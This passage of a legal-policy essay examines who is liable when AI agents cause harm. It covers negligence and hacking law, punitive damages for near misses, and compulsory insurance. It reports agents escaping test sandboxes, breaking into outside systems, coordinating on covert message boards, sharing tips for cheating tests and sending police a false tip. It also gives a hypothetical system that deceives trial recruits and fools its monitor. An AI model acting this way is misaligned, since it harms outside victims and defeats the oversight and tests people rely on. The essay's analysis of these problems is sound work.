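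The lawsuits may have contributed to the collapse, but so may the company's loss of its teenage users and its key engineers, whom Google had hired back. The engineers were worth a great deal to the company, but a court could not have seized them to pay its victims. An AI start-up can lose its value like this long before a case reaches judgment.

Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. States can usually continue suits that enforce their consumer-protection laws, though they must join the other creditors to collect any money. Families with pending or future claims would have a strong reason to pursue Google as well. Conway's ruling gives them an argument for doing so, though it does not bind other courts.

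## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers?

Most people suing over chatbots either used one or lost a relative who did. But an AI agent can also harm people who have never dealt with its developer. Several did in 2026, and those incidents are a good test of whether existing law protects such people.

### What the companies disclosed

In the most serious case, OpenAI reported on 21 July that agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it.

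OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki and used it to share tips for cheating on OpenAI's tests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported that the company said the information was public and that it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts and no changes to SEC data. The same day, the research lab Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had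 tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Transluce's follow-up report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), also described a failed attempt against Canada's national archives. It found no case in which agents had obtained non-public information.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on paid data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that a model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder,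 which the police say was marked as spam and never investigated. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department.

Anthropic considers these events much less severe than four earlier break-ins, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

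In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Could Hugging Face win a negligence suit?

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have useful evidence of carelessness. According to a letter from Representative Casar's office, agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. Each time, OpenAI let the tests continue. In an August letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026), state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. These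 are politicians' accusations, and a court would have to examine them. But if the dates are right, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the July attack was unforeseeable.

The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. If a careless driver wrecks a bridge, the owner can sue for the damage, but a shop that loses customers while the bridge is closed usually can't, because its loss is purely financial. Courts adopted this limit partly because one accident can cost a huge number of people money.

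A company recovering from a break-in mainly pays for investigators, staff time and new security. If the agents deleted its files or disabled its machines, it could argue that they damaged its property, but that argument is weaker if they only copied data. Courts have disagreed about whether harm to data counts as property damage, so Hugging Face could lose even if it proved that OpenAI was careless.

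The victims of Anthropic's four break-ins would also find it harder to hold Anthropic liable because its testing partner built the faulty environment. A company generally isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness unless the work is especially dangerous. The victims could argue that letting a model practise hacking is especially dangerous. They could also argue that Anthropic was itself careless, for example by failing to check the partner's setup before running models without their usual safeguards.

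Ramakrishnan's proposed duty covers behaviour that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it, and it would let victims recover financial losses. But the duty applies to releasing models, and OpenAI was testing the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so courts would need to extend it to internal use.

Comparing an agent with a person can also be difficult. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that agents may do things that would be very hard for any human. An attack on a company by 700 agents at once is presumably an example. The paper suggests giving agents their own legal duties, so that a court would not have to imagine a human in the agent's place.

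Claude's break-ins show another problem with the comparison. A person who sincerely believed that a network was simulated would probably not be guilty of hacking it. But Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, so a court would have to decide whether to compare Claude with someone who was honestly mistaken or with someone who ignored the warning signs.

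### Hacking law and contracts

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, lets prosecutors bring charges and victims sue. A company can usually sue if it lost at least $5,000, and the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in counts towards that sum. Suing under the Act avoids the limit on claims for purely financial loss.

However, the statute requires intent. Someone who orders an agent to break into a bank's computers meets this requirement, just as if they had used any other tool. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that intent is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The statute also rules out civil suits over negligently designed software, which is close to what a victim would allege.

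The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably doesn't cover OpenAI's visits to the SEC and Census sites in any case. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that collecting data from a website open to the public probably isn't access "without authorization". So even a person who did what OpenAI described probably wouldn't have broken a hacking law by visiting those sites.

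Contract law does little for outsiders because they normally have no contract with the developer. Cable and colleagues found that agents had sometimes violated government websites' usage policies, but courts generally enforce such terms only against someone who had notice of them and agreed to them. It is unsettled whether an agent that clicks "accept" without its developer's knowledge binds the developer.

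Anthropic's contract with a testing partner could require the partner to reimburse it for damages caused by the partner's mistakes. That would affect who finally pays, but it wouldn't stop the victim from suing Anthropic.

Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that current law may leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The warning is correct if the developer took reasonable care, and may be correct if the loss is purely financial. It is too pessimistic if a careless developer's agents destroy property, because ordinary negligence law covers that.

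### Should the developer or the user pay?

OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it has no customer to blame. The developer and the operator will less often be the same company as more businesses use agents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines already use them, and that few precedents establish who pays when an agent misbehaves.

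The British test is the best example so far of shared responsibility. The institute chose to allow internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. Anthropic trained the model, which went beyond its task. The model did not take such actions in the other 34 runs, which suggests that internet access alone doesn't explain what happened. Both organisations could have prevented the harm, as with the two barges on a collision course, and each might have been tempted to rely on the other.

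American courts often divide responsibility by percentages. Suppose a break-in costs its victim $10 million, and a jury finds the developer 60% responsible and the user 40%. In some states the victim can collect the full $10 million from either of them, while in others each pays only its own share. Under the second rule, if the user has only $1 million, the victim gets $6 million from the developer and $1 million from the user, and bears the remaining $3 million.

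Making developers pay the full amount protects victims, but a customer that expects the developer to pay has less reason to limit what its agents can reach. Making users pay gives developers less reason to make the model safer, and a small business can't retrain it. According to Forkast, a proposal called the Stop Rogue AI Act would base liability on practical control, so that developers couldn't easily shift responsibility to users. This seems sensible, though a court would still have to decide how much control each party had in cases like the British test, where the institute controlled the connection and Anthropic controlled the training.

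### Could prosecutors charge the company?

Criminal law could fill some of the gaps that lawsuits leave. Prosecutors don't need a victim who can afford to sue, and they can charge an attempt that did no damage, such as the one on the Education Department's website. They can also seek prison for individuals, which helps with the judgment-proof problem because an executive can go to prison even if the company has no money left.

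But an American company is criminally liable only if an employee commits an offence in the course of their work, at least partly to benefit the company. An AI agent isn't an employee in this sense, and the law doesn't recognise it as having a guilty mind. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that lawmakers had written the intent requirement for human offenders, according to Roll Call.

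Anthropic's finding that its models showed "recklessness" doesn't solve this problem, because it describes the models and not anyone at the company. But OpenAI reportedly decided to continue testing after its security systems had twice flagged suspicious activity, and prosecutors could argue that someone there consciously ignored a serious risk. Even that may not be enough, because the federal offence of recklessly damaging a computer also requires the defendant to have accessed it intentionally.

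Punishing a company is also difficult. A court can't imprison it, and the maximum federal fine for a company convicted of a felony is usually $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater. If Hugging Face lost $3 million, OpenAI would pay at most $6 million for each offence, a small sum for a company that can afford to train frontier models. A conviction can do far more damage than the fine if customers or governments stop dealing with the company, but that could also hurt employees who did nothing wrong.

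Prosecutors often agree not to take a company to trial if it accepts reforms and outside monitoring. Such an agreement with an AI developer could work much like regulation, although prosecutors know little about testing AI models.

### The task force's warning

On 9 October, hours after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Cross reports that it called this "not optional". But according to Eastland, the task force did not say what would happen to developers who disobeyed. A warning can't create a new crime or fine, and the administration prefers liability to new rules, so the threat depends entirely on existing law.

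Prompt disclosure would still help victims, who can't sue over a break-in they don't know about. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted over several weeks.

However, a company can disclose only what it has found. The earliest of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January, but Anthropic identified it only in August, after a first search, covering about 141,000 test records, had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A duty to monitor agents and keep usable records might help victims more than a requirement to disclose quickly.

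### What the two bills would change

In early October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

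Hawley has said that the bill is aimed at "reckless" design, but the test for developers is closer to negligence. Negligence is a normal standard for compensation but an unusually low one for a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. If the standard stays this low, a jury could convict someone for an honest mistake that a more careful person would have avoided. An easy fix would be to keep the negligence standard for civil suits and require recklessness for prosecutions.

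Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) is a discussion draft, Targeted News Service reports. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers strictly liable for harm their agents cause.

As described, the two proposals would probably have these effects:

| Incident | Main obstacle today | Hawley–Murphy bill | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
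| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | The loss may be purely financial, and no person is known to have intended the attack | OpenAI is liable if its safeguards were unreasonable | OpenAI is liable even if it was careful |
| Claude breaks into four outside systems | The same, and a partner made the configuration mistake | Anthropic is liable if its safeguards were unreasonable; the partner probably is not, because it didn't know | Anthropic is liable |
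| Claude exceeds its task in the British test | The tester chose to allow internet access | Anthropic's liability depends on its safeguards, and the institute's on what it knew | Anthropic is probably liable, whatever the institute's share of the blame |
| Claude sends police a false tip | Almost no loss | Little change, because nobody's computer was hacked | Little change without a loss to compensate |

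The Hawley–Murphy bill would help victims most when the developer was careless. The CLAIM Act would also help victims when the developer was careful, but how much it would help a company like Hugging Face depends on whether the final text counts purely financial loss as harm.

Ohm has proposed a middle position in which Congress would let people sue developers and the companies using their agents over cyberattacks, but would impose strict liability only for serious injury or death, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Hugging Face would gain a right to sue, but not under strict liability. A patient seriously injured because an agent had shut down a hospital's computers could sue under strict liability.

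## Can liability deter a disaster that no company could pay for?

Even if a court held OpenAI fully liable for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it would order the company to pay only for the harm the agents did, not for the risk that hundreds of escaped agents would do something far worse. The damages from a worse attack could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little reason to prevent one.

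In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe too large to compensate before one happens. After a near miss, meaning a harm that was small enough to compensate but could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe that the developer risked.

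### The clinical trial

Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that nobody could collect the damages. This includes human extinction and disasters that would stop the courts from working, but also smaller disasters that would bankrupt the developer and its insurer. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says insurance policies now tend to top out at around $10 billion. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. Courts could start with a low cutoff for which harms count as uninsurable, and raise it for any developer that proved it had more insurance. Developers would pay ordinary damages for harms below the cutoff and punitive damages for the risk of harms above it.

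Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly. Instead of telling its human supervisors, it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and it fools a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

The harm stops there, perhaps because the system's only goal was to finish the trial. But the company presumably expected the system to recruit honestly, and it couldn't have been sure a failure would be this limited. A system with more ambitious goals might have hidden its behaviour until it could do much more damage.

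Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm from that catastrophe is $2 billion. Dividing this among the participants gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

This could change what the developer does. Suppose better monitoring would cost $500 million and halve the chance of catastrophe, but would not stop the trial from going wrong. Paying for it would save the developer nothing under ordinary damages, but $1 billion under Weil's rule.

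Weil compares this to attempted murder, which carries a longer sentence than an assault that causes the same injury. But a participant who lost $100,000 would receive far more than that, so Weil suggests diverting part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. The developer's incentive doesn't depend on who gets the money, as long as victims keep enough to make suing worthwhile.

### If only one risk in ten leads to a lawsuit

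The example works because the lawsuit is certain. Suppose instead that the system's fault has only a one-in-ten chance of causing a harm that someone sues over. The developer then expects to pay $200 million in punitive damages for creating $2 billion of expected harm. To restore the full incentive, the court would have to multiply the award by ten, to $20 billion in total or $200 million per participant.

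Whether Weil's method does this is unclear. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*

Here *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. *EP* is an elasticity that measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is connected to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. *EA* is the average elasticity across all compensable harms. The participants all suffered the same kind of injury, so the last term equals 1 and drops out.

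Taken literally, the formula scales the award up. A one-in-ten chance of $10 million in harm makes *CT* $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each receives a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million. But Weil then describes estimating *CT* as working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That is $10 million, so each award returns to the original example's $20 million. The two versions give the same award only if the lawsuit was certain from the start.

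The literal version gives the better incentive, but it works only if the developer can pay. If the chance of a lawsuit were 1%, the award would have to be $200 billion. A developer with $50 billion can't lose more than that, so it would expect to lose at most $500 million. The chance of a lawsuit would have to be at least 4% for this developer to take the full $2 billion into account. At any lower chance, the required award would be more than the developer could pay, which is the judgment-proof problem again.

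Courts would also have to decide whether to base the multiplier on each defendant's own chance of being sued or on the average. *Deterrence and Damages* points out that the two approaches have different effects. Suppose courts multiplied every award by ten, and a developer halved its chance of being sued without making a catastrophe any less likely. Its expected payment would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion. If the court instead used the developer's own chance, the multiplier would rise to 20 and the developer would gain nothing. But the court would then need to know how often that developer's failures go undetected, which is very hard to find out.

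### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested charging developers extra for near misses. Hanson's *Foom Liability* considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and wants a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real but cost little if it isn't. The scenario requires many things to go wrong at once, so Hanson expects many near misses, such as an AI system trying and failing to hide its plans, for every full disaster.

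Hanson would make developers strictly liable, require them to carry insurance, and set damages by the formula

*D = (M + H) × F^N*

where *H* is the victims' harm and *M* and *F* are numbers that policymakers choose. Here *N* is how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
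- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property.

A jury using this formula wouldn't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But the result depends heavily on *F* and on how many conditions the jury counts. The clinical-trial system was clearly an agent and clearly deceptive. One could also argue that it had a wide range of tasks and that its owner monitored it negligently. If *M* is $10 million, the total damages for the $10 million of harm would be:

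| Conditions counted | If *F* is 2 | If *F* is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | $80 million | $500 million |
| Four | $320 million | $12.5 billion |
| All eight | $5.1 billion | $7.8 trillion |

With *F* at 5, two debatable conditions raise the damages from $500 million to $12.5 billion. This supports Weil's criticism in the AXRP interview that the formula leaves juries more discretion than it seems to. Several of the conditions are matters of degree, and there is no obvious reason to give all eight the same weight. Weil's own formula is at least meant to measure the right quantity, the harm the developer risked, but its inputs are much harder to estimate. Weil would welcome a simpler formula that approximated it, but doesn't think anyone knows enough yet to write one.

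### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that neither proposal works if a near miss is unlikely to come before a catastrophe. A developer that expects its system either to behave well or to cause a catastrophe, with nothing in between, has no reason to fear punitive damages.

Weil replies that the proposal only needs each dangerous system to be likely to produce a near miss before it causes a catastrophe. If a statute has already established the rule, the near miss doesn't have to happen, because developers who expect one will take precautions. Weil can imagine several kinds of near miss. For example, a system might have narrow goals and not care about being caught, like the one running the trial, or it might try to take over and fail.

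The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and Claude models broke into real companies' systems, but neither came close to a catastrophe. They show that serious failures of control can be discovered while the damage is still small. They are weaker evidence about future systems, which may be better at hiding what they do. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, worries that the most capable systems might get away with misbehaving, and Weil agrees that this is a real uncertainty.

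The proposal would also not cover some of the most informative near misses, because a plaintiff generally has to prove an injury before a court will consider punitive damages. When agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, they did no known damage that anyone could sue over. A failed attempt to make a biological weapon might be much more alarming and still injure nobody.

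### Preventing only the small harms

Developers might also respond to the threat of punitive damages by preventing the small harms that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. The company in the example could have a person phone every recruit to check that they had agreed to take part. This would catch the deception in this trial, but the system would be just as prone to deceive people elsewhere.

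Weil's formula deals with part of this problem. If the phone calls protect half of the participants, the remaining 50 still divide the full $2 billion in punitive damages, or $40 million each. The developer can reduce that total only by reducing the risk of catastrophe or by preventing every compensable harm.

The second option is a large loophole. If the calls protect all 100 participants, nobody sues, and the developer pays nothing for the risk even though it hasn't changed. The closer a developer gets to eliminating visible harm, the more it gains by eliminating what remains.

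The elasticity terms help less than one might expect. Suppose the system also causes another $10 million of harm to other patients through ordinary dosing mistakes, and the elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the mistakes. The deceived participants then share about $1.67 billion and the other patients about $330 million. The total is still $2 billion, because the formula compares each elasticity with the average.

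If the company stopped the deception but not the dosing mistakes, the other patients would receive the whole $2 billion. This makes the rule harder to evade, but a court would be awarding $2 billion over injuries that have little to do with the catastrophe. The justification for the award weakens as courts count more harms as near misses, but if they count only closely related harms, developers have fewer to eliminate to avoid the award. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could easily find harms that are closely related to uninsurable risks.

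### Asking a jury for the odds

A jury would have to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe that never happened, and experts disagree enormously about such risks. Weil suggests basing the estimate on tests of the model. For each way the model could cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that it was capable of doing so, and another would estimate the chance that it would do so if it were capable. Multiplying the two chances by the size of the harm, then adding up the results for all the ways tested, would give a minimum estimate of the expected harm.

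Juries already put a value on pain and suffering, and Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. Weil argues that liability can still deter developers when individual juries are wrong, as long as juries aren't biased in one direction, because a developer responds to the average award it expects.

If jury awards vary randomly but are right on average, they give a developer the right incentive only if it can pay the highest awards. Suppose half of juries would award $1 billion and half $3 billion, for an average of $2 billion. A developer with only $2 billion would pay an average of $1.5 billion, so it would have less incentive to prevent the harm. Trout also expects awards to vary so much that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee in advance instead.

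The estimate matters most for extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, even ignoring future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would therefore justify $80 billion in punitive damages, and a one-in-ten-million chance $8 billion. It is hard to imagine evidence that would let a jury tell those two chances apart. Even at one in a million, the damages might be more than the developer could pay.

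Jurors may also overestimate a risk because they know something went wrong. Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi argued that this hindsight bias makes juries bad at setting punitive damages. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argues that their evidence doesn't justify changing the system. Weil wants juries to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer acted, but also argues that juries have an advantage over regulators because they know how the system failed. Weil's two positions are compatible if jurors use the failure only as a clue to what the developer should have noticed, but that is hard for jurors to do.

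Weil's best reply is that regulators can't avoid these estimates either, since any safety rule rests on the assumption that the danger is large enough to justify the rule's cost. But a regulator often needs less precision than a jury, which has to choose a number. To require a $30 million precaution, the regulator only has to be confident that the benefit exceeds $30 million.

### The malice requirement

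American courts generally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough, and a developer can be strictly liable without having been careless at all.

Many economists think this requirement is a mistake. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) likewise finds no economic justification for requiring reprehensible conduct. Weil's proposal follows the same logic, since a developer whose system destroys the legal system certainly escapes liability. But it goes further than the usual economic argument, which concerns harm that happened but went unpunished, by charging the developer for harm that never happened.

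Courts haven't adopted the economists' view. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests this is partly because punitive damages also express society's disapproval, which seems out of place when a company did nothing outrageous. Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop the requirement but probably won't.

Some near misses would satisfy it anyway. If OpenAI did keep its tests running after its security systems had twice flagged suspicious activity, a jury might find that reckless. Constitutional limits on the size of the award would still apply.

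### Two hundred to one

The U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) arose from a car accident. State Farm refused to pay the $50,000 limit of Curtis Campbell's policy to settle claims against him, and assured him that his assets were safe. A jury then found him liable for $185,849. He and his wife sued the insurer, and Utah's highest court upheld $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation.

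The Supreme Court held that this violated the Due Process Clause. It declined to set a fixed limit but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be acceptable. If the compensatory damages are substantial, the maximum may be one to one.

Weil's award has a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of 200 to 1. At nine to one, the participants could receive no more than $90 million in punitive damages, which is 4.5% of the $2 billion risk. At one to one, they would receive $10 million, or 0.5%. If courts also increased the award because lawsuits were rare, the ratio in the one-in-ten example would be 2,000 to 1. Utah's court had defended its award partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm the Campbells suffered, which comes close to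 rejecting the economists' reason for multiplying damages.

The U.S. Supreme Court has said that a higher ratio of punitive to actual damages may be justified if an especially bad act caused little financial loss, or if the injury is hard to detect. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), it let stand a $10 million punitive award, more than 500 times the $19,000 in actual damages, but TXO had acted in bad faith.

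A later case, *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), may be a bigger obstacle than the ratio. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. A court can consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff.

Nearly all of the $2 billion in Weil's example is risk to people other than the 100 participants. If the $1 trillion catastrophe would have hurt all of the roughly 330 million Americans equally, each person's share would be about $3,000, and a 0.2% chance of losing $3,000 is worth $6. The 100 participants together could therefore point to about $600 of expected harm to themselves.

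A court could distinguish the cases. One of the Court's reasons was that a company can't properly defend itself against claims about people who aren't in court, because it can't show, for example, that another smoker knew the danger. But a developer could dispute the risk of catastrophe at trial. The Court also objected, however, that juries would have to speculate about how many other people were injured and how seriously, and a catastrophe that never happened would require even more speculation. The Court does allow juries to treat conduct as more blameworthy because it endangered many people. That would help justify some punitive damages, but probably not an award calculated from the danger to everyone else.

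### What legislation could change

Congress or a state legislature could remove some of these obstacles but not others:

| Obstacle | What a statute could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Malice or recklessness requirement | Abolish it, for AI cases alone if legislators prefer | Blameworthiness would still count when a court reviewed the award under the Constitution |
| Limits on the size of awards | Give developers clear notice, and set comparable civil penalties | The limits on high ratios and on punishing harm to outsiders |
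| Juries' estimates | Prescribe a formula and the tests to use | Uncertainty about the true risk |
| Developers that prevent only small harms | Base the award on the risk of catastrophe, however small the injury | Developers that prevent every small harm would pay nothing |
| No near miss | Nothing through lawsuits over near misses | The whole problem |

Weil is more hopeful about the second row, because a statute could give companies advance notice of the penalties they face, which is one of the Supreme Court's main concerns. But notice would not remove the Court's objection to punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and a legislature cannot overrule the Court's reading of the Constitution by ordinary statute. It could try to avoid the problem by having the state collect the money as a civil penalty, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

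Legislation would also be faster. A court can't announce a rule until a suitable case reaches it, and the first near miss might come too late. A statute could set out now what developers would owe. It could also correct the rule, found in almost every state, that damages for a death don't include the value of the victim's life to the victim. Taken literally, that rule means a developer would owe nothing for a quick and painless extinction, because no relatives would survive to claim a loss. Weil doubts that courts would go that far, but the rule could still lead them to undervalue smaller disasters.

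Even a good statute would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no assets in the United States. Weil suggests treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's judgments, but acknowledges that one between the United States and China may not be feasible.

Weil notes that when legislatures reform tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue, and some state legislators have been reluctant to oppose the technology industry. Weil was still promoting the plan in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), and hopes to have it ready for when politicians are considering something more drastic, such as a ban on training the most powerful models.

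## Could compulsory insurance, taxes or compensation funds fill the gap?

Insurance premiums and taxes fall due before anything goes wrong, so they can influence a developer even when a danger gives no warning and there are no near misses to punish with punitive damages. They are also far smaller than the damages after a disaster. A developer with $2 billion can't pay for a $10 billion accident, but it can pay $100 million to cover a 1% chance of one. Compensation funds serve mainly to pay victims.

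### How a premium changes a developer's choice

In the earlier example, a $30 million precaution cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. A developer with $2 billion skips it because it reduces the developer's expected loss by only $16 million. If the law requires insurance for the full $10 billion, the premium is $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. The precaution then saves the developer $80 million in premiums, which is more than it costs, so the developer takes it.

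Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken precautions. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) shows that compulsory cover can otherwise make companies less careful. If the premium is $100 million with or without a $10 million precaution, an insured developer would skip the precaution, though an uninsured one would take it to protect its own assets. Shavell finds that in such cases, banning liability insurance may work better than requiring it.

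Full cover also leads developers to drop projects that would earn less than the premium, such as one that would earn $50 million but cost $100 million to insure. This second effect demands less of the insurer, which has to know roughly how dangerous such projects are to set the premium, but not how carefully each developer runs its own.

Premiums might also correct a developer's underestimate of its own risk, which liability does not. In the earlier example of five developers, the most optimistic one released a dangerous model because it expected to pay only $20 million in damages. An insurer that estimated the risk correctly would charge it $100 million. However, if several insurers compete, the lowest quote will tend to come from the most optimistic insurer.

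### When do insurers reduce harm?

Insurance can weaken a customer's reason to be careful, an effect known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the company did not fund the research.

Some insurers do a lot to reduce risk. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers American nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the government did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Other insurers have made things worse. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff which found that cyber insurers had helped clients hire lawyers who hid damaging information about hacks.

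Trout concludes that insurance can improve safety most where companies have poor incentives to begin with, especially for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Whether insurers achieve this depends on several conditions:

- **Few, large customers.** An insurer will study one $500 million policy much more closely than a thousand small ones.
- **A specialised insurer.** Mutuals, which their customers own, have the best record, because the customers keep any money that safety saves.
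- **Little competition between insurers.** Otherwise a rival can undercut the insurer that paid for the safety research.
- **Clear and preferably strict liability.** Under negligence, an insurer can cut its losses by winning legal arguments or by keeping the industry's standards low.
- **Harm that appears soon.** If claims arrive decades later, as they did with asbestos, higher premiums come too late to change anyone's behaviour.

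Pollution insurance seems to have reduced large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes did harm when the pollution was frequent and minor.

Frontier AI meets the first condition and could meet most of the others. The main doubt is whether anyone can price the risk. Insurers have coped with unfamiliar dangers that they knew about. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums that year. But insurers hadn't considered the danger behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and affordable terrorism cover largely disappeared afterwards. People have at least discussed AI catastrophe at length, but insurers have no past losses from which to calculate a premium.

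Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Insurers could still refuse to cover developers that lack particular safeguards, and charge more to those with larger operations. The higher premiums would discourage risky projects without rewarding care, so much of the benefit depends on insurers learning which safeguards work.

### What AI insurance covers now

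AI developers buy ordinary business insurance, including general liability policies for injury and property damage, errors-and-omissions policies for faulty work, and cyber policies. When Trout wrote, few of these policies mentioned AI, but brokers expected them to cover most of the AI losses seen by then, partly because courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

Insurers have since begun to remove the ambiguity. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published two forms for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. As *The coverage gap* explains, one excludes both bodily injury and "advertising injury", which includes defamation. The other leaves cover for physical harm in place. If a retailer's chatbot encouraged a customer's suicide, a policy with the first form would probably not cover the family's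 lawsuit against the retailer.

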